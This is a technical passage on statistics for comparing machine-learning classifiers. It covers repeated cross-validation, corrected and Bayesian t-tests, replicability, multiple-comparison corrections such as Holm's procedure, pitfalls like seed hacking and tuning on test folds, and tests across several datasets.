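In Eve and colleagues' main simulation, each split used 1,000 examples for training and 250 for testing. After 200 splits, the sample gain was about 5 for ridge regression and for an ensemble of decision trees, 10 for a small neural network and 15 for random features, a method that fits a ridge regression to 50 randomly generated features. On real images and product reviews, the gain reached about 11 after 20 splits. In every setting they tried, it was still rising after five splits, when every example had served in a test set and many researchers would stop.

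The figure for ridge regression is 5 because the whole dataset has 1,250 examples, five times as many as one test set. Ridge models trained on different splits are nearly identical, so once every example has been tested, another split adds little information. Random features draws new features each time it trains, so two models get different examples wrong. One model's score on one test set therefore depends a lot on which features it drew, and averaging over many models removes this variation. A gain of 15 would correspond to 3,750 test examples, three times as many as the dataset contains. The gain can be this large because the comparison is with a single, noisier model.

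Retraining a model on the same split with new random starting weights is much less useful than retraining it on different splits. Eve and colleagues trained each method 20 times on 100 examples, using either one fixed split or 20 different ones. For random features, the sample gain was 2.3 on the fixed split and 9.3 on the different ones. Ridge regression has no randomness of its own, so repeating it on the same split gained nothing, while changing the split gave a gain of 3.9.

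### Deciding when to stop

A researcher can estimate from the first few splits whether more will help. Eve and colleagues call their statistic the redundancy, ω. For each pair of splits, they take the examples that both splits held out for testing and compute the correlation between the two models' losses on them. They average this correlation over all pairs and multiply it by the share of the data in each test set. The sample gain is then approximately

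$$G_K\approx\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,\omega}$$

Suppose a researcher repeatedly splits the 1,000 texts at random into 900 for training and 100 for testing. If two models' losses on the same text have a correlation of 0.8, ω is 0.08. Ten splits are then equivalent to a test set 5.8 times as large, and 100 splits to one 11 times as large. If the correlation is only 0.3, these multiples rise to 7.9 and 25, so going beyond ten splits helps much more.

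Across 663 simulated settings, the redundancy after three splits had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the sample gain at 20 splits. Redundancy predicts the gain less reliably within a single study. In a separate check, a single run's redundancy after three splits had a correlation of −0.65 with the logarithm of the gain after 200 splits, and its redundancy after five splits had a correlation of −0.73. The formula also does not account for examples being test data in one split and training data in another, which lowers the gain when data are very scarce.

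The statistic requires a loss for each example, so it applies to accuracy but not to macro-F1. A researcher who reports macro-F1 can still compute the statistic from each text's errors as a rough guide.

### Why this does not rescue the naive test

The naive t-test treats 200 splits as 200 separate test sets. Eve and colleagues found that they were equivalent to between 5 and 15, so repetition makes the average more precise, but by far less than the test assumes.

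The sample gain also leaves out one source of uncertainty. Eve and colleagues measure each model's true performance on a very large separate dataset and subtract it from the model's score, which removes the variation between trained models. If a dataset happens to be poor training material for a method, all the models trained on it will perform worse than usual, but this won't count as error. A sample gain of 15 therefore doesn't mean that cross-validation estimates the learning algorithm's expected performance as precisely as 15 test sets would. The sample gain also describes one method's score, while a comparison concerns the difference between two.

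### The right order and a significant result

Eve and colleagues also compared pairs of neural networks directly. They drew 50 small datasets from a large collection of tissue images and ran cross-validation with 20 random splits on each. They established the true order of the networks from about 245,000 other images, then counted how often cross-validation gave the same order and how often the corrected t-test found a significant difference in the right direction.

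| Networks compared | Images in each dataset | True gap in accuracy | Right order, one split | Right order, 20 splits | Significant, 20 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 and WideResNet101 | 100 | 0.067 | 70% | 100% | 6% |
| DenseNet121 and WideResNet101 | 500 | 0.036 | 72% | 100% | 10% |
| DenseNet121 and WideResNet101 | 800 | 0.040 | 76% | 100% | 32% |
| MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121 | 300 | 0.009 | 46% | 82% | 0% |
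| MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121 | 500 | 0.003 | 46% | 70% | 0% |

Twenty splits gave the right order far more often than one split did, but the test result was seldom significant. Of the 14 comparisons with a clear true difference, nine never produced a significant result after 20 splits.

The second row suggests that the corrected test was too cautious for these networks. If its standard error had been right, a 10% chance of finding a significant difference would mean that cross-validation ranked the networks correctly in only about three quarters of the datasets, but it did so in all 50. Much of the variation between splits probably came from randomness in training individual networks, which largely averages out over 20 splits but still enlarges the corrected standard error. When Eve and colleagues compared each network with itself, the test found a significant difference less than 3% of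 the time on average, below the intended 5%.

Ranking two methods correctly is easier than establishing that they differ. Ranking by average score produces a winner even when the methods are equal, so it doesn't protect against false positives. With 800 images, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121 differed by only 0.0006, and the order after 20 splits was right 54% of the time, which is close to chance. A researcher who must choose between two methods that need similar resources can reasonably take the one with the higher average after many splits, but a claim in a paper that one method is better needs more support.

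Repetition can also reveal failures that a single split usually misses. On 3,000 product reviews, Eve and colleagues found that the language model BERT had slightly higher average accuracy than XLM-RoBERTa. XLM-RoBERTa won most individual splits but sometimes failed to learn at all. With a single split, BERT ranked first in 24% of datasets, and a larger test set didn't help. With twenty splits, enough of the failures appeared that BERT ranked first in 56%.

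### How often the verdict changes

Two researchers with the same dataset, methods and test can reach different verdicts because they shuffled the data differently. A test has low replicability if its outcome depends strongly on this random partition. Bouckaert and Frank (2004), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Significance Tests for Comparing Learning Algorithms*, argued that researchers should judge tests on replicability as well as on false positives and power. They compared several popular tests using standard algorithms and benchmark datasets. According to *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, they found the 5×2 t-test, which depends heavily on a single fold difference, unsatisfactory and preferred the corrected resampled t-test.

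An early measure of replicability repeated an experiment ten times and counted it as replicable only if all ten verdicts agreed. Bouckaert (2004), in *Estimating Replicability of Classifier Learning Experiments*, objected that this treats one dissenting verdict the same as five, and that the figure falls if one repeats the experiment 100 times instead of ten. He proposed using the probability that two runs on the same dataset agree. If a share q of all partitions give a significant result, this probability is

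$$r=q^2+(1-q)^2$$

The chance that two researchers will agree is lowest, at 50%, when half the partitions give a significant result. If three in ten do, they will agree 58% of the time.

Bouckaert estimated the probability for several ways of turning cross-validation scores into a test. The table gives the average for the data source with the lowest agreement, and the false positive rate at the 5% level.

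| Values entered into the test | Test | False positive rate | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold differences from one run | Wilcoxon | 11% | 73% |
| All fold differences from repeated runs | Wilcoxon | 55% | 81% |
| One average per run | Wilcoxon | 60% | 78% |
| Sorted averages | Wilcoxon | 4% | 90% |
| Sorted averages | t-test | 4.5% | 91% |

With a single run, reshuffling the data changed the verdict in about a quarter of cases. Repetition made the verdicts more consistent, but the second and third rows show that a consistent test can still be invalid. A test that almost always finds a difference, or never finds one, will give consistent verdicts.

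The sorted averages in the last two rows come from the scheme Bouckaert prefers. For ten runs of ten folds, the researcher sorts the ten differences within each run, averages the smallest differences across runs, then the second smallest, and so on. This gives ten values for an ordinary t-test with 9 degrees of freedom. For A and B, p is about 0.14 if the fold differences are roughly normal, close to the corrected test's 0.15. The scheme works because the repeated runs make the estimates of the mean and spread more stable while the number of values stays at ten.

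Repeating the study on new data is a harder check. Berrar (2024), in *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, asked how likely a significant result is to be significant again, in the same direction, when another researcher draws new samples from the same source. He found that a p-value just below 0.05 predicts this hardly better than a coin flip, and that p = 0.01 corresponds to a probability of about 0.75.

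Suppose a study finds a gain exactly at the significance threshold, and the true gain equals the observed one. A repeat of the study will then find a gain above the threshold about half the time. The true gain may well be smaller, because significant estimates tend to be too large, and in that case a repeat is even less likely to reach the threshold.

### The Bayesian correlated t-test

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that A is better than B, which a p-value does not. It requires a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible difference was before the experiment. Updating the prior with the data produces the posterior distribution.

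Corani and Benavoli (2015), in *A Bayesian approach for comparing cross-validated algorithms on multiple data sets*, developed such an analysis for cross-validation. They model the fold differences as normal values that share one mean μ, one variance and one correlation ρ. They proved that ρ = 0 always fits the observed scores best, whatever those scores are, and therefore adopt Nadeau and Bengio's value instead of estimating it. With a prior that treats all values of μ as equally plausible, the posterior is a Student distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom:

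$$\mu\sim t_{J-1}\!\left(\bar d,\ \left(\tfrac1J+\tfrac{n_2}{n_1}\right)S^2\right)$$

The Bayesian posterior for the difference is centred on the mean difference, and its scale is the standard error from the corrected t-test. For A and B after ten runs, the centre is 0.020 and the scale is 0.0139. The probability that A is better is 92%, which is one minus the one-sided p-value of 0.08.

The posterior becomes more useful with a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences that the researcher decides in advance are too small to matter. Benavoli and colleagues use ±1 percentage point for accuracy. With a region of ±0.01 in macro-F1, the posterior gives a 76% probability that A is better by more than 0.01, 22% that the two are practically equivalent, and 2% that B is better by more than 0.01. With the naive standard error of 0.0040, the first probability would have been 99%.

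Benavoli and colleagues applied this to five classifiers on 54 datasets, which gave 540 comparisons. They declared a practical difference or practical equivalence only if its probability exceeded 95%.

| Corrected t-test at the 5% level | Comparisons | Practically different | Practically equivalent | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 199 | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant | 341 | 0 | 74 | 267 |

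Only about one in five of the non-significant comparisons supported equivalence, and 40 of the 74 that did were between a decision tree and a slightly modified version of it. For most pairs of algorithms, a non-significant result meant that there was too little data to tell whether the two were equivalent or different.

The 1,000 texts are too few to show equivalence within ±0.01. Even if A and B had the same average score, with the same spread between folds, the probability of equivalence would be only 53%. Reaching 95% would take about 7,600 texts.

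### Choosing the region, and objections

Benavoli and colleagues call 1% a reasonable choice for classification and say that other fields may need other values. The choice strongly affects the result for A and B:

| Region | A better | Equivalent | B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.005 | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| ±0.01 | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| ±0.02 | 50% | 50% | Less than 1% |

A researcher who picks the region after seeing the scores can therefore make A look better or equivalent at will. The region should be based on how the classifier will be used, for example on the smallest gain that would justify a slower model or on the cost of replacing an existing system. A region conventionally used for accuracy may not suit macro-F1, where a difference of 0.01 can come from one or two texts in a rare class or about fifteen in a common one. When no particular use is intended, reporting the probabilities for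 several regions lets readers apply their own.

The 95% threshold is open to the same objection as the 5% level, since it also turns a continuous quantity into a verdict. Benavoli and colleagues concede that any automatic rule loses information, and suggest basing the threshold on the loss from each decision. If the loss from a wrong decision is 20 times the loss from making none, the researcher should decide only above 95%. If it is four times as large, 75% is enough, and the researcher would just choose A.

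The posterior also depends on the prior. Treating all differences as equally plausible is hard to defend for two text classifiers, because most changes to a good classifier have small effects. A researcher who expects differences of around 0.01 in either direction could use a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. With that prior, the same fold scores give about a 35% probability that A is practically better and 63% that the two are equivalent. The flat prior gave A a 76% probability of being practically better partly because it leaves out what researchers know about such comparisons.

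The Bayesian version relies on the same correlation value, with all its weaknesses. If the true correlation between folds were 0.2 instead of the assumed 0.1, the probability that A is practically better would fall from 76% to 69%, and the same probability for B would rise from 2% to 7%. Corani and Benavoli add that the usual correction ignores the extra correlation from testing the same texts in several runs, although Nadeau and Bengio's derivation starts from shared test texts.

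Berrar notes that statisticians still disagree about whether to abandon significance tests, and that some defend the p-value as meaningful when used properly. In any case, testing for practical equivalence doesn't require Bayesian statistics. A researcher can compute the corrected 90% confidence interval and declare equivalence if all of it lies inside the region of practical equivalence. For A and B, the interval runs from −0.003 to 0.043. It extends well beyond 0.01 and includes zero, so the data establish neither equivalence nor a difference.

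## What changes when many models, settings or datasets are compared?

The corrected t-test accounts for the dependence between folds in a single comparison that the researcher chose in advance. Most papers make several comparisons, and researchers often choose settings, seeds or datasets after seeing some results. Zeng and colleagues separate fold dependence from p-hacking, which is trying analyses until one is significant. A better test solves the first problem, but p-hacking comes from incentives and research habits, so it can make a paper's results misleading even if each test is valid.

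### The chance of at least one false positive

If a researcher runs m independent, valid tests at the 5% level on equally good methods, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1-0.95^m$$

The number of tests depends on whether the researcher compares one new method with each rival or every method with every other.

| Methods in the paper | New method against each rival | Chance of a false positive | All pairs | Chance of a false positive |
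|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 tests | 10% | 3 tests | 14% |
| 5 | 4 tests | 19% | 10 tests | 40% |
| 7 | 6 tests | 26% | 21 tests | 66% |
| 10 | 9 tests | 37% | 45 tests | 90% |

Comparisons within one paper are not quite independent, because a new method that happens to do well on these particular texts gains on all its rivals at once. When the seven methods are equally good and equally noisy, this dependence lowers the chance of at least one false positive in six tests from 26% to about 20%. An invalid test raises that chance much more. Zeng and colleagues measured a 19% false positive rate for the naive t-test on one run of ten folds. At that rate, six independent tests would give at least one false positive 72% of the time.

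The same arithmetic applies to subsets of the data. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from the COSEAL research network, warns against testing subsets after the full dataset has failed to give a significant result, because 20 subsets tested at 5% should yield one significant result by chance.

Many researchers don't correct for multiple comparisons. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews 71 studies of SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples of rare classes. Of the 52 that ran a significance test, 27 corrected for multiple comparisons. Another 19 ran only uncorrected pairwise tests, although those 19 compared their method with a median of six competitors.

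### Holm's procedure

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests, m. With three tests, a p-value must be below 0.0167 to count as significant. Holm's procedure gives the same protection but rejects more false null hypotheses. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. The first p-value that fails and all the larger ones are not significant.

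As an example, Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006) compares an untuned version of the decision-tree program C4.5 with three tuned versions on 14 datasets.

| Version compared with untuned C4.5 | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Significant under Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf size and pruning tuned | 0.016 | 0.0167 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Yes |
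| Leaf size tuned | 0.019 | 0.0167 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | Yes |
| Pruning tuned | 0.607 | 0.0167 | 0.05/1 = 0.05 | No |

Holm's procedure finds two differences and Bonferroni only one.

The looser thresholds still keep the chance of any false rejection at or below 5%. Suppose that $m_0$ of the m null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first true one, it has rejected only false ones, so at least $m_0$ hypotheses remain and the threshold is at most $0.05/m_0$. The chance that any of the $m_0$ true hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most $m_0 \times 0.05/m_0$, or 5%. This holds even if the tests aren't independent, as when methods are scored on the same texts.

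Holm's procedure requires valid p-values. The naive p-value for A and B after ten runs was 0.0000025, which is below even the strictest threshold for 45 comparisons, about 0.001. A researcher therefore needs to correct each p-value for fold dependence before applying the procedure.

Unnecessary comparisons can also reduce statistical power. Demšar advises against testing all pairs when the question is only whether a new method beats the existing ones. For studies that need all pairs, García and Herrera (2008) extend Demšar's recommendations with more powerful procedures in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*.

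### Reporting the best of several runs

Holm's procedure only works if the researcher counts every test, including those that never reach the paper. Suppose a researcher compares A and B with a single run of ten folds, and 30% of possible partitions of the 1,000 texts would give a significant result. Reshuffles are independent, so after ten of them the chance of having at least one significant result to report is 97%. If only 10% of partitions gave a significant result, the chance would still be 65%. Trying five folds, then ten, then more repeats also raises the chance, but by less, because those results overlap. The researcher can avoid the problem by fixing the design in advance, or by averaging all the runs and applying the corrected test to the whole set.

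Choosing the best of several random seeds can also inflate results, even when the folds stay fixed. Roth trained models with up to 100 seeds on 1,965 datasets and compared the best AUC with the average. For random forests, the best of five seeds was 0.012 above the average, the best of ten 0.016 and the best of 100 0.026. For logistic regression the gain was zero, because its training has no randomness. In another of Roth's experiments, the gain from ten seeds was 0.045. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) calls the practice "seed hacking" and describes it as a particular risk in private machine learning, where training adds random noise to protect individuals' data.

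### Tuning on the test folds

Researchers can also select a flattering number without meaning to. For example, a researcher might try eight settings of A, run cross-validation on each, keep the one with the highest mean macro-F1, and test it against B on the same folds.

Suppose all eight settings are exactly as good as B, and the nine scores are independent and equally noisy. If the standard error of each difference is 0.0139, as the corrected test estimated for A and B, the best setting will beat B by 0.014 on average. A will then be significantly better in the corrected test about 12% of the time, instead of the 2.5% that a two-sided 5% test allows in that direction. The effect would be smaller for similar settings, because they make similar errors, and larger if more settings were searched.

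Choosing the settings separately within each training set, for example by an inner cross-validation, avoids selection bias because no test fold influences the choice. B should be tuned the same way, since tuning only one method gives it an advantage unrelated to which algorithm is better. According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, significance tests don't remove this bias from the studies it reviews, because researchers ran the tests on the same folds they had used to choose the settings.

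Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, measured the effect of leaving the search for the best pipeline out of a significance test. Alve simulated studies of 40 people in which the data carried no information about who had a condition. In each study, a search picked the best of several candidate pipelines, each covering every step from preprocessing to classifier. A permutation test then shuffled the diagnoses many times to see how often chance alone gave an AUC at least as high as the observed one. One version reran only the winning pipeline on each shuffle, while the other repeated the whole search.

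| Candidate pipelines | False positive rate, winner frozen | False positive rate, search repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 10% | 3.3% |
| 8 | 24% | 4% |

Choosing among eight pipelines had raised the observed AUC but not the shuffled AUCs in the frozen version. The significance threshold was therefore an AUC of about 0.67, but repeating the search showed that it should have been 0.72.

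The rates are rough because each comes from only 25 to 30 simulated studies. The 24% is six studies out of 25, which is compatible with a true rate from 9% to 45%. Also, the null hypothesis is that there is nothing to learn, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to comparing two classifiers that both work.

### Many records from one person

Alve's main simulation examined a different error. Studies with wearable sensors often divide each person's recording into many time windows and count every window as a separate observation. Alve simulated 20, 40 or 80 people with 8 to 30 windows each, again with no real effect, and applied four tests to the same predictions.

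| What the test treats as independent | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Windows, in a rank test | 70–80% |
| Windows, in a bootstrap | 68–80% |
| People, in a bootstrap | 10–17% |
| People, in a permutation test that reruns the analysis | 2.5–10% |

Every test used cross-validation that kept each person's windows in one fold. This stops a classifier from recognising people it has already seen, but it doesn't make the windows independent. In the simulation, two windows from the same person had a correlation of about 0.74 on each feature. If the classifier's scores were as strongly correlated, Baygin and colleagues' formula for effective sample size would reduce 760 windows from 40 people to about 53 independent observations. Recruiting more people didn't lower the false positive rate, because each new person added more windows that the test wrongly counted as independent.

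Significance under the permutation test also differed between two real datasets. For 55 people with wrist sensors, the AUC for detecting depression was 0.928, with p = 0.005. For 38 students with smartphone data, only seven of whom had symptoms, it was 0.636, with p = 0.17. On the student data, the AUC ranged from about 0.62 to 0.82 over six partitions, so a researcher who reported one favourable partition could have made a weak result look strong.

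### One difference per dataset

Answering Dietterich's Question 9, whether A also beats B on other kinds of text, requires several datasets, and the statistics then become simpler. Each dataset gives one number, the difference between the two methods' average scores. Demšar points out that cross-validation is used here only to estimate that number, so the dependence between folds doesn't raise the false positive rate. The test estimates noise from the variation between datasets, which are usually independent.

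Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two methods across several datasets. Unlike folds, separate datasets can provide the independent differences that the test needs. Demšar prefers it to a t-test because a gain of 0.01 may mean different things on different datasets, and one extreme result can dominate an average. In the example with C4.5, tuning the leaf size raised the AUC on ten of the 14 datasets, lowered it on two and left it unchanged on two. The ranks in favour of tuning sum to 93 and those against to 12. For 14 datasets, the smaller sum must be 21 or less for significance at 5%, so the improvement is significant, with a p-value of about 0.01.

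The test needs at least six datasets to give a significant result at the 0.05 level. If A wins on all N datasets, the two-sided p-value is $2/2^N$, which is 0.0625 for five and 0.031 for six. (Demšar's table for the sign test, which only counts wins, lists five wins out of five as significant, but its critical values are for a one-sided test.) With six datasets, A must win on all of them, and if A is truly better on 80% of datasets of a given kind, that will happen only 26% of the time. If the differences are roughly normal, the test would detect the same advantage about 60% of the time with ten datasets and more than 90% of the time with twenty. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a large benchmark collection, notes that studies typically use twenty datasets or fewer.

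Adding datasets helps only if the researcher chooses them without regard to the results. Demšar simulated researchers who tended to pick datasets that favoured one method, and the tests gave significant results more often as this bias grew. He used the bias to control the size of the difference between methods, and noted that choosing datasets this way in a real evaluation would be cheating.

Demšar also warns against the common habit of counting only the datasets on which a difference is significant. If model A beat model B on 1,000 independent datasets but never significantly, the count would be zero, even though luck could not explain the wins. The opposite error is to read too much into separate tests. Benavoli and colleagues used the corrected t-test to compare naive Bayes with its more elaborate relative on 54 datasets, and 19 of the p-values were below 0.05. Holm's procedure would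 keep 12 or 13 of them as significant.

### More than two methods

For several methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each dataset and compares their average ranks $R_j$. With k methods and N datasets, the statistic is

$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2-\frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

The four versions of C4.5 had average ranks of 3.14 (untuned), 2.89 (pruning tuned), 2.00 (leaf size tuned) and 1.96 (both tuned). These ranks give a statistic of 9.28, which a less conservative version of the test converts to an F value of 3.69. This is above the 5% threshold of 2.85, so the versions are not all equivalent. As a rule of thumb, the chi-squared approximation needs more than ten datasets and more than five methods, and smaller studies can use exact tables.

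The p-values in the Holm table come from dividing the difference between two average ranks by its standard error, $\sqrt{k(k+1)/6N}$, which is 0.488 here. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili object in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) that this makes the result for A and B depend on which other methods are in the study. Suppose A beats B on ten of 14 datasets. Comparing only these two by rank gives p = 0.11. Adding ten mediocre methods that always finish between A and B lowers p to 0.0005, although the results of A and B are the same. They recommend tests that use only the two methods in question, such as the Wilcoxon test. The maintainers of the UCR archive now run pairwise Wilcoxon tests with Holm's procedure.

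### Carrying along the uncertainty of each dataset

The Wilcoxon test gives the same weight to a difference of 0.02 whether it was measured on 100 texts or 100,000. To account for dataset size, Corani and Benavoli first run their Bayesian t-test on each dataset, which gives the probability that A is better there. They then treat the datasets as independent trials with these probabilities and calculate the chance that A wins on more than half of them. If this chance exceeds 95%, they declare A better.

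For the 1,000 texts, the probability that A is better was 92%. If two other datasets give 70% and 60%, A is better on all three with probability 0.39 and on exactly two with probability 0.46. The chance that A is better on a majority is therefore 84%, which is below 95%. A Wilcoxon test would use only the three positive differences.

In simulations with 50 datasets of 25 to 1,000 examples, Corani and Benavoli's test and the Wilcoxon test both kept the false positive rate at or below 5%. Corani and Benavoli's test was less powerful than the Wilcoxon test after one run of cross-validation but generally more powerful after ten. Repetition helps because it reduces the uncertainty on each dataset, up to a limit set by the corrected variance.

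Corani and Benavoli also compared five classifiers on 54 real datasets. Their test found the same seven differences among the ten pairs of classifiers on each half of the datasets and on all 54, while the Wilcoxon test found three on each half and six on all 54. Their test's consistency is partly due to the narrower scope of their conclusions, which, as they acknowledge, apply to the datasets in the study and not to the population from which those datasets came.

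### Claims to be state of the art

Papers often summarise a comparison over many datasets by calling a method "state of the art". Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that this phrase promises more than the highest average score, and that readers also expect a meaningful gain, wins on most tasks and a ranking that doesn't hinge on a few of them. Oh took ten public leaderboards, covering language, vision, speech, video, tables and time series, and compared every pair among the top 20 models, or 14 on two of them. Each pair's winner on average score then had to pass three checks:

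- The average gain is more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the gains across tasks.
- The winner is ahead on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Reversing the ranking would require removing more than 20% of the tasks.

About 52% of all 1,702 pairs failed at least one check. The share ranged from 39% on a leaderboard of 57 school and professional subjects to 75% on a time-series leaderboard scored by squared error, and it exceeded half on six of the ten leaderboards. On the two benchmarks with only eight datasets, the Wilcoxon test was significant for just 7% and 9% of pairs.

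Oh did not check the wording of individual papers against their results. Often more than 30% of papers at a major conference mention "state-of-the-art" in their abstracts, but we don't know how many of those claims would fail. The 52% figure covers pairs of leading models, many of them nearly tied, and near ties should fail such checks. The thresholds are also judgement calls, though the failure rate on the subject leaderboard stayed above 30% when Oh varied any one of them.

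Using more tasks did not help much, as the failure rates on that leaderboard were about the same with seven subjects as with all 57. This is because the relative size of the gain and the share of wins describe how a model's advantage varies between tasks. Adding tasks gives a more precise estimate of that variation but does not reduce it.

Oh proposes changing how papers describe their results rather than requiring new experiments or a particular test. Authors could write "ranks first on this benchmark" and give the share of tasks won and the size of the gain. Reviewers would ask whether the wording matches the numbers, conferences would add that question to their checklists, and leaderboards would show confidence intervals.

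### Objections to requiring tests

Benavoli and colleagues want machine learning to abandon significance tests. They argue that no two classifiers are exactly equal, so the null hypothesis is always false and enough data will reject it. Very different results can also produce similar p-values. On two of their 54 datasets, the corrected test gave p-values of about 0.001, but the fold differences spanned 35 percentage points on one and seven on the other.

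These are good reasons to print an interval beside the p-value, and they are strongest when data are plentiful. A researcher with 1,000 texts or eight datasets can't collect enough data to make a trivial difference significant. A significant result from a valid test also indicates which method is better, and that conclusion can be wrong even if the two methods are never exactly equal. Demšar replies to the critics that tests offer some reassurance that a result is not random, provided researchers run them correctly and interpret them cautiously. He adds that test results should not decide whether a paper is published, since a new algorithm may have merits that no test measures.

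A more practical objection is that engineers only need to know which model has the best average. Oh accepts choosing a model this way but not claiming that it is superior, because it may be weak on the one task an engineer cares about. Another objection is that experienced researchers already know how noisy rankings are. Oh answers that knowing this hasn't changed how they write. Authors who hedge are at a disadvantage when others don't, so conferences have to set the rules, much as medical journals adopted a common checklist for reporting clinical trials.

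Requiring a test can also produce misleading p-values, as when researchers test on the folds they used for tuning. Under the COSEAL guidelines, researchers should therefore define their tests together with the experiment, before they see any results. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, lists other proposals, including stricter significance thresholds, sample sizes based on statistical power, and pooling effect sizes across varied datasets. Dropping tests would not by itself give readers better evidence. Only 24 of the 71 studies in the SMOTE review reported standard deviations, so in most of the studies' tables a reader can't tell whether the best score, often printed in bold, beats the next one by more than the variation between runs.
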